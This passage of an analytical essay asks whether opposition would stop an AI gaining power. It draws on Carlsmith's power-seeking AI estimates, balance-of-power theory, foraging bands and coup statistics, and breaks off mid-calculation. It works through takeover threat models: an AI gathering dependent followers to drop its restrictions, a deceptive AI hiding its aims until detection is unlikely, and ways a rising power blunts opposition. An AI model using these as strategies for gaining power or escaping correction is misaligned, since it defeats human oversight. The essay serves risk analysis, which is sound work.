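# Would Opposition Stop an AI That Gains Power? Backlash, Rival Coalitions and the Failure Rate of Power Grabs

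## The argument that opposition would stop an AI gaining power

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether people could lose control of their societies to AI systems, and how. Some expect a sudden seizure of power. Others expect AI systems to gradually gain human supporters, money and authority until nobody can take these things back. A common reply to both groups is the opposition argument, which holds that growing power provokes resistance. On this view, governments, competitors and the public would notice an AI system that was becoming too strong and would stop it, as people have stopped most of those who tried to seize power in the past.

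A bid for power is an attempt by a person, group, state or AI system to gain control over others without their consent. It may take one night or several decades.

### How an AI system could gain power in steps

One worry is that an AI could gain power gradually under ordinary conditions. A company releases an AI system with restrictions on what it may do and whom it may reach. People come to rely on it, and some ask for fewer restrictions. Each permission the company grants brings the system more users, money or access, so more people stand to lose something if the next restriction stays in place.

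*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on advanced AI and national security, describes such a process. AI systems begin by writing emails and handling administrative work. Each gain in efficiency makes society more dependent on them, until it can no more switch them off than it can switch off its power grid. Armed forces also come to depend on AI, because a force without it would lose to one that had it. Control passes to the machines without a coup, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes a similar outcome. If AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people will hand most decisions to them, as drivers may soon hand over driving. The systems could also use manipulation to take control of decisions that nobody handed over.

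In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI assistant to two hundred million people. At launch the assistant may answer questions and draft documents. It may not carry memories from one conversation to the next, write to anyone except its user, spend money, or work for more than an hour without a person's approval. People who live alone ask for memory, and the company adds it. Owners of small firms then notice that the assistant has enough information about their accounts to pay suppliers. A competitor already allows payments, so the company allows them too, and later it drops the one-hour limit. By the third year, tens of thousands of firms cannot run payroll without the assistant. When a regulator proposes restoring the one-hour limit, users form an association, raise money and write to their legislators, many with letters they asked the assistant to draft. The regulator backs down. The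 association then demands that the assistant be allowed to deal with public offices on its members' behalf.

These users are the assistant's followers, meaning people who defend, obey or depend on an AI system and so add to its influence. The restrictions disappear whether the assistant deliberately nudged its users toward the campaign or only did what they asked.

### The four premises

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines two prominent scenarios of gradual loss of control. He objects that they contain only feedback that makes the danger worse. Nobody in them organises, strikes, riots or votes to stop the trend. He calls this missing process countermobilisation, and he expects it because earlier technological upheavals produced it.

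Laid out in full, the opposition argument needs four premises.

1. People notice the AI system's gains and trace them to their source.
2. Those who notice the gains decide to oppose them.
3. The opposition acts in time and with enough strength.
4. History supports this expectation, since most bids for power fail.

If the first premise is false, opposition never starts, or it starts against the wrong target. Attribution means establishing which system, and which people behind it, caused an event. The letters in the invented case show how it can go wrong. A legislator who receives ten thousand letters assumes they reflect the views of ten thousand voters, and she has no obvious reason to ask who drafted them or who first suggested writing them.

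If the second premise is false, people know about the AI's gains and tolerate them. The owner of a firm that relies on the assistant has a reason to give it more permissions, and politicians have a reason not to anger the owner. There may still be backlash, meaning a hostile public, political or commercial reaction to an actor's conduct or growing influence, but it may be weaker than the support.

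The third premise can fail even when opposition is large and determined, because opponents take time to organize. The AI's opponents might include a countervailing coalition, a group of otherwise separate actors who combine to limit one that is growing too strong. The response lag is the time from the first detectable sign of a bid for power to action that limits it. This delay matters more when acting would cause more disruption the longer opponents wait. The one-hour limit causes users some inconvenience in the assistant's first year, but by the third year it stops wages from being paid.

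The first three premises describe events that must all happen. If each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 73%. The fourth premise offers history as evidence that the individual chances are high. How good that evidence is depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to succeed, and on the base rate, the share of those cases that had a given outcome. Failed coups are an obvious source of evidence, but the assistant in the invented case never does anything that resembles a coup. If the fourth premise is false, or true only of cases unlike an AI system, the other three might still hold, but someone would have to defend them on other grounds.

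Jedlička's examples support the second premise more than the third. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rioters destroyed threshing machines, but grants that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also lists hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage AI training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, and concedes that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. These examples show that people do resist, so he has good grounds to call a scenario without resistance incomplete. They give less reason to think resistance would succeed, and he claims only that conflict would open up more possible futures. In one of the futures he sketches, workers, service firms and infrastructure providers whose livelihoods depend on AI form an "AI-loyalist" bloc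 and defend AI against its opponents. The assistant's users would fit into such a bloc.

Where the argument is weakest also depends on how fast the AI tries to gain power. A sudden strike, such as an AI system taking over computer networks or weapons within days, would be hard to overlook once it began, and few people would welcome it, but they might not be able to respond fast enough. Slow accumulation leaves plenty of time to respond, but each step may be small, legal and popular, so people might not notice the attempt or might not mind it. An AI could also combine the two approaches. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes AI systems that behave well long after their release because open attempts to gain power are not yet worth the risk of detection. If other events later weaken society enough, such an attempt could become worth the risk.

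### Failing and not trying

The opposition argument is about what would happen after an AI system made a bid for power. People often make it alongside two other reassuring claims. One is that AI systems would not want power on such a scale, and the other is that they would want it but hold back for fear of failing. Either claim could be true or false whether opposition was strong or weak.

Many writers on AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal and that capable agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the usefulness of power does not imply that an agent will pursue it, still less to the point of disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other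 people, fairness and the law. If he is right about AI systems, deliberate bids for power would be rare. His argument includes no estimate of how those rare bids would end, and it is less reassuring about the assistant, whose users may seek power on its behalf.

Fear of failure is harder to separate from failure itself, since strong opposition produces both. In a later essay Carlsmith sets out what an AI system would have to weigh before "going rogue", his term for seeking power in harmful ways that its makers did not intend. He names the chance of success and four attitudes: how much the system values the power it would gain (ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (inhibition), how much it dislikes trying and failing (failure aversion), and how content it is with its best alternative (satisfaction). He gives no formula, but one can write the comparison as an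 inequality. With p for the chance of success and the initials A, I, F and S for the four attitudes, going rogue looks better to the system when

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

which, so long as A is larger than I, is the same as

p > (S + F) / (A − I + F).

His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million and then live in hiding, with even odds of getting away with it. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that success is worth 10 to her, minus 2 for the lying and stealing, that failure is worth −6 in total, and that her present life is worth 3. Attempting the theft then has an expected value of only 1, so she stays honest. She would attempt it only if her chance of success were above 9/14, or about 64%.

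Opposition lowers p in the inequality, and it also raises F if a failed attempt leads to shutdown or retraining. But a system that expects its makers to replace it soon has little to lose. Setting F to zero and S to 0.1 in the example lowers the threshold to just over 1%. Such a system would try even when its chance of success was very small, so almost all of its attempts would fail. That is consistent with the opposition argument, even though opposition would not have deterred the attempts. Conversely, a system that overestimates its opponents may be deterred from an attempt that would have succeeded.

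Deterrence is even weaker when an AI gains power gradually. If the assistant asks for a higher spending limit and the company refuses, the assistant loses almost nothing and can ask again next year.

### Whether takeover would be easy

Carlsmith uses the framework to criticise the older literature on AI risk, including some of his own work. In his reading, the classic arguments rely on a single superintelligent AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. Because p is close to 1, the consequences of failure stop mattering, and because many routes are open, the AI can choose one that violates few of its inhibitions. It then satisfies the inequality if it values world control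 even slightly more than its best alternative.

Carlsmith argues that if taking power would not be easy for an AI, we can't conclude that it will try just because power would be useful to it. We have to look closely at its motives and options. People who make the opposition argument are in effect denying that a takeover would be easy. But showing that a takeover would not be easy falls well short of showing that it would fail, and Carlsmith thinks some danger remains even when takeover is not easy. He finds it disturbingly plausible that very fast progress would give the first superintelligent AI a decisive advantage. He also thinks that AI development is heading by default toward a broader kind of vulnerability, in which people keep their power only because they actively restrict their AI systems or because the systems choose not to take it.

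### Carlsmith's estimate

The 2021 report puts numbers on the whole chain of events. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true. The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

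| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
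| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The fifth premise is that opposition fails. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that many AI bids for power, taken together, would end in disempowerment, assuming AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. This is different from the chance that any one system's bid would succeed. Even after that much damage, he thought it more likely than not that people would recover. The fourth premise also reflects some of his confidence in human reaction, because he expected early scares to prevent some of the damage.

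Carlsmith used "correction" to mean people noticing that an AI system is seeking power and preventing it. Some corrections would be easy, as when a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be far harder to remove. Carlsmith expected large failures to set off wider reactions, including product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans that would seem out of the question in calmer times. He pointed to human cloning and nuclear power as technologies people have held back from. Defenders might also have their own AI tools.

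But he listed several ways correction could fail. Capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to learn from mistakes. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so that careful developers fell behind careless ones. He also doubted that a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI event short of catastrophe, would be enough. People may fix the visible behaviour but not its cause, and more capable systems will be better at predicting which behaviour gets them caught. He compared this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remained an unsolved problem more than thirty years later. In a footnote he added that AI systems might at some point seek power openly, with some human support or tolerance, which is close to the assistant's position.

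In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving a new figure for disempowerment alone. He repeated the higher total in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The original estimate of 5% was lower partly because it allowed for the chance that nobody would build such systems. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his other four numbers also gets about 10%.

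The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely to exist than Carlsmith did, but were much less worried about what would follow. Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far their record on shorter-range questions carried over to long-range ones. Replacing only his 2021 estimate of 40% for disempowerment with the superforecasters' 5% lowers his total from about 5% to about 0.6%.

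## When others combine against a rising power

Scholars of international relations have long debated what happens when one state grows much stronger than the rest, a question close to the one that divides Carlsmith and the superforecasters. No world government protects weak states from strong ones, so weak states have to protect themselves. Many scholars have thought they reliably do, and some trace the idea to a speech by the Athenian orator Demosthenes in the fourth century BCE. If these scholars are right, a rising power creates its own opponents, and the opposition argument is supported by a general mechanism as well as a list of failed coups.

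### How a rising power creates opponents

Fiammenghi's 2011 article *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* describes how other states react as one state gains power. While the state is weak, its allies welcome every gain, because a stronger partner helps to deter their common enemies. Those enemies notice the gains, but coordinating against a minor power would take more effort than the danger justifies. Once the alliance is strong enough to be safe, further gains do little for the allies and keep increasing the leading state's control over them. Eventually the allies have more to fear from their partner than from their enemies, and some leave. Their departure encourages the leading state's rivals. Neutral states realise that they may soon face a winner they cannot resist, and they pick a side. From then on, each time the leading state gains power, it loses more through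 departing allies and new enemies than it gained.

Balancing means arming or allying against a rising power. Scholars call a state's buildup of its own forces "internal balancing" (McCallion, 2024, *Grand strategy*). External balancing means joining forces with other states, which produces an opposing coalition.

The best-known version of the theory comes from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* appeared in 1979. Waltz argued that states balance against power itself, even when a strong neighbour is friendly, because its intentions can change faster than anyone can build an army. He thought a balance results from each state looking after its own survival, even if no state wants or plans one, much as competing firms push down a price that each of them would like to keep high. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth,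 2007) quotes his claim that hegemony, the dominance of one state over the others, has led to balance in every century we can examine. In 2000 Waltz called American dominance after the Cold War unnatural.

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than power alone. How threatening a state seems depends on its total resources, how near it is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how aggressive its aims appear. During the Cold War, most industrial countries sided with the United States, even though its alliance was stronger than the Soviet Union's. This is hard to explain if states simply oppose the stronger side. Walt's theory could explain it because the Soviet Union had a large army next to Western Europe and its neighbours feared its aims.

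Waltz's version implies that an AI that acquired enough money and access would provoke opposition even if it had never harmed anyone, while Walt's implies that people would also have to see it as dangerous.

### Why coalitions fail to form

Some states side with a rising power instead of opposing it, which scholars call bandwagoning. During the Napoleonic Wars many states joined France, some out of fear and others in the hope of gaining territory. Buck-passing means leaving others to oppose a rising power, and it can isolate a state that is willing to do so. In 1809 Austria would have preferred to join a coalition, but it fought France almost alone.

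Buck-passing is tempting because of the free-rider problem, in which states benefit when a rising power is stopped whether or not they helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five states face a stronger neighbour. Stopping it takes 60 units of resources, and success is worth 20 units to each state. If all five contribute equally, each puts in 12 and has a net gain of 8. If one stays out, the other four put in 15 each and still have a net gain of 5, while the one that stayed out gains the full 20. Each state would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out, but if two do, the remaining three must put in 20 each and gain nothing overall.

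A state with enough at stake can escape this problem. If stopping the neighbour were worth 70 to one of the five, that state would put up the whole 60 alone if it had to.

The number of states on each side can be misleading, and Fiammenghi argues that scholars should look instead at how secure the rising state is. Denmark and Saxony sided with Napoleon, but this made little difference because Austria, Britain and Russia were each strong enough to endanger France. In 1807 France was the strongest power in Europe but in growing danger, whereas in 1739 it had been less dominant and very safe. Germany was also safer in 1887, when Chancellor Otto von Bismarck had surrounded it with treaties, than in 1905, when it was much stronger. An AI system could likewise lose to one determined government despite having many supporters, or survive the disapproval of most governments if none of them could act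 effectively.

### Tests outside modern Europe

Scholars built balance-of-power theory largely from the history of modern Europe, so European evidence cannot show whether it holds elsewhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests it on eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years. They include Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BCE, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and colleagues, who edited a book from the same project, separate two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that states usually balance against a would-be hegemon. The second is that, as a result, systems with two or more leading powers are more common than those dominated by one.

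The cases showed no general tendency toward a balance of power. States tried to resist, but often failed. In China, several large states competed for more than two centuries, and rivals of the state of Qin repeatedly formed coalitions against it. Qin bribed ministers in rival states, turned its opponents against one another and conquered the last of them in 221 BCE. Assyria's neighbours also formed coalitions, but Assyria dominated the region for more than a century before the Babylonians and Medes destroyed it.

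According to Wohlforth and colleagues, the outcome depended mostly on factors that balance-of-power theory leaves out. One was whether a conqueror could govern what it took. Rome drew defeated Italian communities into its army and, in time, into its citizenship, so each victory gave it more soldiers for the next war. An empire that has to guard every new province against revolt gains much less from expanding. It also mattered whether new states could enter the system from its edges, since they sometimes restored a balance that the older members had lost. Free riding weakened coalitions, as did early uncertainty about which of several growing states would become dangerous. Shared beliefs about rank also played a part. In East Asia, for example, many governments accepted China's senior position.

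Eight systems are too few to give a base rate, and the researchers did not pick them at random. But a few clear exceptions are enough to refute a theory supposed to hold everywhere. All of these empires eventually fell, which a defender of Waltz could cite in reply, but Waltz admitted that he could not predict when a balance would form. If opposition to an AI system took as long as opposition to Assyria, it would be little comfort to the people living under the system in the meantime.

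In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon thinks a "weak" version of the theory might survive. According to his blog post *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, this version keeps the pressures that Waltz described but no longer ties them to his predictions about how whole systems turn out. If the opposition argument were weakened in a similar way, it would keep its second premise, that people decide to oppose a rising power, but would have much less historical support for its third, that they act in time and with enough strength.

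### Armies and navies

Even in modern times, some very strong states have met little organised resistance. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) compares how great powers reacted over the past five centuries to dominant states in Europe and to the leading sea power in the wider world. Great powers frequently combined against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. The more sea power one state held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were, and other states allied with it more often than against it.

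Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. An army can cross a border, occupy land and replace a government. A navy can do little of this by itself, and sea powers have mostly wanted access to markets. In a passage from their article, reproduced in the blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), they list the reasons for joining a dominant sea power. It can offer protection against a land power or an old rival. It is usually also the richest state, so its partners gain from trade. If it looks likely to win a war, its allies can expect a share of the spoils. Other countries may resent unfair terms of trade, but Levy and Thompson think this is minor compared with the fear of invasion. They cite the British writer Norman Angell, who argued in 1915 that the world feared German militarism more than British naval dominance because only militarism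 interfered with people's social and political freedom.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Fiammenghi points out that Levy and Thompson's leading sea powers include Portugal and the Netherlands, which never came close to dominating other states, so nobody needed a coalition to stop them. This weakens the early evidence more than the evidence from Britain and the United States. A count of coalitions also misses internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own forces rather than relying on allies. Germany, for example, built a battle fleet before the First World War largely to challenge Britain.

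The explanation could be wrong even if the pattern is real. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, contrast it with the political scientist John Mearsheimer's emphasis on how hard it is to invade across water. If Mearsheimer is right, states tolerate a distant sea power mainly because it cannot easily invade them, and the benefits of trade matter less. The two explanations imply different responses to a power that is both useful and very close.

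Gartzke and Lindsay's own statistics suggest that sea powers are not especially peaceful. Among countries with similar military spending, those with unusually large navies receive more diplomatic recognition but also start more military disputes. Levy and Thompson studied only how great powers reacted. Britain conquered much of India and Africa while the other great powers made no lasting alliance to stop it. A power can avoid alarming those strong enough to form a coalition while doing enormous harm to people who are too weak to form one.

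### When opposition stops paying

Fiammenghi combines these conflicting findings in what he calls the security curve, which relates a state's power (its share of all the capabilities in the system) to its security (its chance of survival). At first, more power makes the state safer. Past a point he calls the security threshold, further gains provoke so much opposition that they make the state less safe. If the state keeps gaining power anyway, it reaches an absolute security threshold, beyond which even a coalition of all the others could not stop it. Opposing it is then pointless, so the others side with it, or "bandwagon", and its security rises again.

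Fiammenghi puts the security threshold for land powers at about one third of the system's military capabilities, a figure he takes from an earlier study by Levy and Thompson of Europe between 1495 and 1999. The absolute threshold should in principle be one half, because a state with more than half of all capabilities is stronger than all the others combined. He lowers it to about 45% because allies never cooperate perfectly.

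He gives no formula for this adjustment, but it is easy to write one. Let s be the leading state's share of capabilities, so that its opponents hold 1 − s. Suppose that they fail to use a fraction w of their strength because they disagree, delay or stay out of the fight. The leading state is then stronger than the coalition when

s > (1 − w) × (1 − s),

which is the same as

s > (1 − w) / (2 − w).

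The threshold is 45% if opponents waste about 18% of their strength, and one third if they waste half. Fiammenghi expects serious balancing to begin at one third, so a coalition that wastes half its strength would start to form just as it lost its chance of winning.

Fiammenghi calls the one-third figure preliminary and thinks each system may need its own thresholds. This is a weakness, because a curve with adjustable thresholds can fit almost any outcome. After the fact, a defender of the theory can place the state between the thresholds if a coalition formed, and below the lower one or above the higher one if none did.

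It is hard to know why no coalition has formed against the United States since the Cold War. Fiammenghi thinks it is because the country is past the absolute threshold, while Levy and Thompson think it is because the country is a sea power. One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask why other states did not combine against the United States earlier, when it was still rising. Fiammenghi answers that the Soviet Union roughly balanced it for decades. When the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed, the United States passed the threshold before anyone had time to respond, and the gap was then too wide to close.

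Some scholars reply that other countries did oppose the United States, but more mildly, through diplomatic efforts to restrain it that these scholars call "soft balancing". In 1999 the French foreign minister Hubert Védrine said that all French foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power. But no military alliance against the United States followed, and Kaufman and colleagues cite critics who consider soft balancing no different from ordinary diplomatic friction. Public complaints about a strong power are therefore weak evidence that anyone will stop it.

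A rising state can also try to get through the dangerous middle of the curve by reducing opposition. Fiammenghi describes three ways to do this. The state can hide its aims, as Adolf Hitler did by repeatedly claiming that his goals were limited, although Fiammenghi doubts that this works for long. It can appeal to shared ideas, as Philip of Macedon did by presenting himself as the heir of Greek civilisation. Or it can make itself useful, as the United States did after the Second World War, when it paid for much of Western Europe's recovery and became the leader of a group of friendly states. In 2010 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, urged European governments to spend more on their armed forces, and they declined. They did not see the United States as a threat, and it was already paying for much of their protection.

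This kind of generosity uses up resources that the rising state could have spent on growing stronger, and the state has little reason to keep helping others once it is too strong to oppose. Game theorists have studied a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players cooperate because each expects to need the other's cooperation later. If one player will soon be able to end the game, the other has a reason to stop cooperating now. States that accept a rising power's help should therefore turn against it before it reaches the absolute threshold, if they see the threshold coming.

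### Would-be dominators in foraging bands

People also restrain powerful individuals in groups far smaller than states. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) surveyed descriptions of dozens of small societies, including many hunter-gatherer bands. Many of these societies had no strong leaders, and Boehm argued that their members deliberately kept it that way. The rest of the group jointly dominated anyone who tried to become its master. Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, in contrast to chimpanzee groups, where a dominant male can intimidate the others.

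Groups usually began with mild measures. If a man gave orders, people gossiped about him, laughed at him or ignored him. If he persisted, they might move away without him or expel him. Groups sometimes killed men who had become violent and could not be controlled any other way. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that when a hunter among the !Kung of the Kalahari brought home a large animal, people insulted the meat so that he would not start to think of himself as a chief.

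Conditions in a small band make such opposition easy. Everyone knows who is becoming too powerful, and people can discuss it the same evening. Even a strong man can be killed with a weapon while he sleeps. Free-riding is also less of a problem, because mockery takes very little effort and others notice who refuses to join in.

Boehm also argued that people lived this way for most of human prehistory, which is the claim his critics dispute most strongly. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), point to richly furnished graves and large monuments that predate farming, and to societies that alternated between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. They conclude that early societies varied far too much for recent foragers to represent them all. Other anthropologists attribute equality more to circumstances than to deliberate control of people who seek power. Where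 people can easily move away and nobody stores much food, a would-be ruler has few ways to make others obey.

Boehm's survey shows how groups can restrain someone who wants power, but it can't provide a success rate to support the opposition argument. If such a person did take power, his society would no longer look egalitarian, and a study of egalitarian societies would be less likely to include it.

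### An AI that threatens no territory

None of these researchers studied AI, so applying their findings to it is inference. An AI system that gained influence by being useful would probably have more in common with a sea power than with a land power. The hypothetical payroll assistant has no army and claims no land. Firms get cheaper bookkeeping from it, and governments may expect economic growth. A country that refuses it may fall behind those that accept it. These benefits resemble the ones Levy and Thompson think attracted allies to sea powers. Walt's theory also predicts weak opposition, at least while the assistant shows no sign of hostile aims. Waltz's theory predicts stronger opposition, but it fits the historical evidence less well.

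The assistant even has an advantage over a state that spends money to win goodwill, because its users pay for the service that makes them less likely to oppose it.

The comparison with sea powers is less convincing if Mearsheimer's explanation is right. Distance would not protect the assistant from suspicion, because it already works inside firms and public offices. Governments might come to see its position there as a threat to their authority, much as they would see a foreign army on their border. They might also object to its owner. A government that trusted the assistant could still refuse to let a foreign company handle its citizens' wages. Competing AI systems might also hold the assistant back, unless they gained more by cooperating with it.

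Boehm's bands suggest that opposition is easiest when it starts early and the people opposing lose little by it. A !Kung band lost nothing by insulting a hunter's meat. Refusing to let the assistant make payments in its first year would have been a similarly mild step, but the company that refused would have lost customers to a competitor.

It is hard to place an AI on Fiammenghi's curve, because nobody knows how to measure the share of a society's capabilities that an AI controls. A state in the middle of the curve is strong enough to frighten others but weak enough for them to stop. An AI assistant might never be in that position. People have little reason to remove it while it only drafts letters, and by the time they have a good reason, firms may be unable to pay wages without it.

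## How often bids for power fail

Balance-of-power theory gives reasons to expect opposition, but people who argue that opposition would stop an AI that gains power often rely on a simpler claim, that most bids for power have failed. Political scientists have counted some kinds of bid, so the claim can be checked separately for each of those kinds. The results depend heavily on what researchers count as an attempt and on how long the winners must hold power for the attempt to count as a success.

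### Coups

Coups are the best-documented bids for power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open effort by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the sitting chief executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet hardliners who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed. Between 1950 and 2010 there were 457 attempts, and 227 of them (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate was similar in most of the world, from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia. Europe's was lower, at 33%, but it had only 12 attempts.

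Later versions of the data have hardly changed the result. *Coups and Regimes*, which uses the figures up to 2023, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes, or 49.9%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at more than 490. Powell and Thyne's most recent addition, still provisional, is an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, when soldiers fought for several hours against troops loyal to the military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani. Tchiani, who had come to power in 2023, survived, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Powell and Thyne have announced that they will revise their list substantially. Ten more failures would lower the success rate only to about 49%, but a change in what counts as an attempt could move it further.

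*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six lists of coup attempts, with success rates from about 40% to 51%. The paper's own list has 477 attempts by military officers between 1950 and 2017. It counts an attempt as successful if the officers held power for ten days, because foreign governments' reactions can still undo a coup in its second week. By that definition, 229 attempts (48%) succeeded.

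The success rate varies widely with who leads the coup. Coups led by defence ministers, chiefs of staff or members of a ruling junta succeeded 76% of the time (about 146 of 191), while those led by officers outside the political elite succeeded only 29% of the time (about 83 of 286). Rank matters less than political position. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser was an outsider when he helped overthrow Egypt's king in 1952, but he belonged to the junta by 1954, when he pushed aside General Naguib. Albrecht and colleagues think senior officers win more often because they can coordinate better. They also cite the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that junior officers struggle to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. Soldiers who believe the new government is already in place have little reason to die for the old one, so the same bandwagoning happens within hours instead of years.

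So most coups from below do fail, and most coups from above do not.

### Mass uprisings

An uprising needs far more people than a coup. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) counts campaigns that tried to remove a national leader or win independence for a territory. A campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). It counted as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and through its own efforts. India's campaign for independence counts as only a partial success because the British left more than a year after its peak.

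Researchers found 628 such campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Another 16% of the nonviolent campaigns and 12% of the violent ones partly succeeded. Overall, most campaigns did not fully achieve their goal.

Resistance campaigns have done much worse recently. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010, while the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8%. In a 2022 article Chenoweth reported that nonviolent success rates were at their lowest in more than a century. One reason is that campaigns shrank, from an average peak of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Movements also came to rely on street protests, which disrupt a government less than strikes do. Governments meanwhile learned to infiltrate movements and provoke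 them into violence. They also tried to keep their own forces loyal. In 2000, police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on a crowd, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in it. Since then, Harvard Magazine reports, authoritarian governments have purged officers whose loyalty they doubted and borrowed troops from abroad.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, dispute the best-known conclusion from these data, that peaceful methods work much better than violent ones. They found misreported results and estimates that changed under modest changes to the statistical model. Their criticism mainly concerns the comparison between methods. The opposition argument depends more on the overall success rate, which is below half whether or not their criticism is right.

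A larger problem is that these figures could support either side, because an uprising is both a bid for power and opposition to somebody who already has it. When Bahrain's government crushed a mass movement in 2011, a bid for power failed, and so did an attempt to remove an unpopular ruler. The fall in success rates since 2010 would be reassuring if an AI system were in the protesters' position, but if the system were already established, or helped to keep a government in place, the same fall would mean that people had become less able to remove it.

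### Attempts to dominate a region

Nobody has compiled a list of bids to dominate whole regions that is comparable to the coup data. Historians of Europe usually name five since 1500: the Habsburgs under Charles V and Philip II, France under Louis XIV, France under Napoleon, and Germany in each of the two world wars. In each case, the leading state tried to control the other great powers through war but failed to gain lasting control. Most people probably have this record in mind when they say that bids for power fail.

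Five cases are too few to establish a failure rate with much precision. If each bid had a 45% chance of success, all five would fail about 5% of the time. Some historians also doubt that the Habsburgs or Louis XIV wanted to dominate the continent, and excluding them leaves only three cases. The standard of success is also much stricter than the seven-day rule for coups. Napoleon and Hitler would both count as successes under that rule, since each controlled most of continental Europe for several years.

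Including other regions raises the success rate to one in five. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer counts the United States as the only modern state to dominate its own region, while Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan tried and failed. The United States expanded over about a century, in a hemisphere where no other great power was based. Wohlforth and colleagues describe how Rome and Qin, in earlier periods, overcame all their main rivals.

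Choosing Europe as the test case also favours the opposition argument. Europe still has many separate states because nobody conquered all of it for long. China in 300 BCE was also a system of competing states, but people now think of it as a single country, largely because Qin won. A researcher who looks for bids for power only in places where several powers survive will mostly find failures.

### New religious movements

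An AI system that gathers followers is more like the founder of a religion than a general. Founders of religions usually start with a few followers and no army, and they gain influence because others choose to believe or obey them.

The sociologist Rodney Stark judged a religious movement's success by how much it influenced behaviour, culture and public policy in a society. In a 1996 article he guessed that no more than one movement in 1,000 would attract over 100,000 followers and last a century. If he was right, religious movements fail far more often than coups or uprisings. But his figure is an informed guess, because many small movements disappear without leaving any record, and it covers no fixed period. It also counts many movements whose founders never wanted control over anyone outside their group.

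Many religious movements die out because few people join or because nobody can replace the founder. Opposition is not the main reason for most of these failures. The hypothetical payroll assistant, with its two hundred million users, has already passed the stage at which most religious movements fail. Movements that had already become large are a better comparison, and their record is more mixed.

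In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996) Stark showed how a movement could grow very large without any sudden gain. He assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and that their number grew by 40% each decade. After n decades there would be

1,000 × 1.4ⁿ

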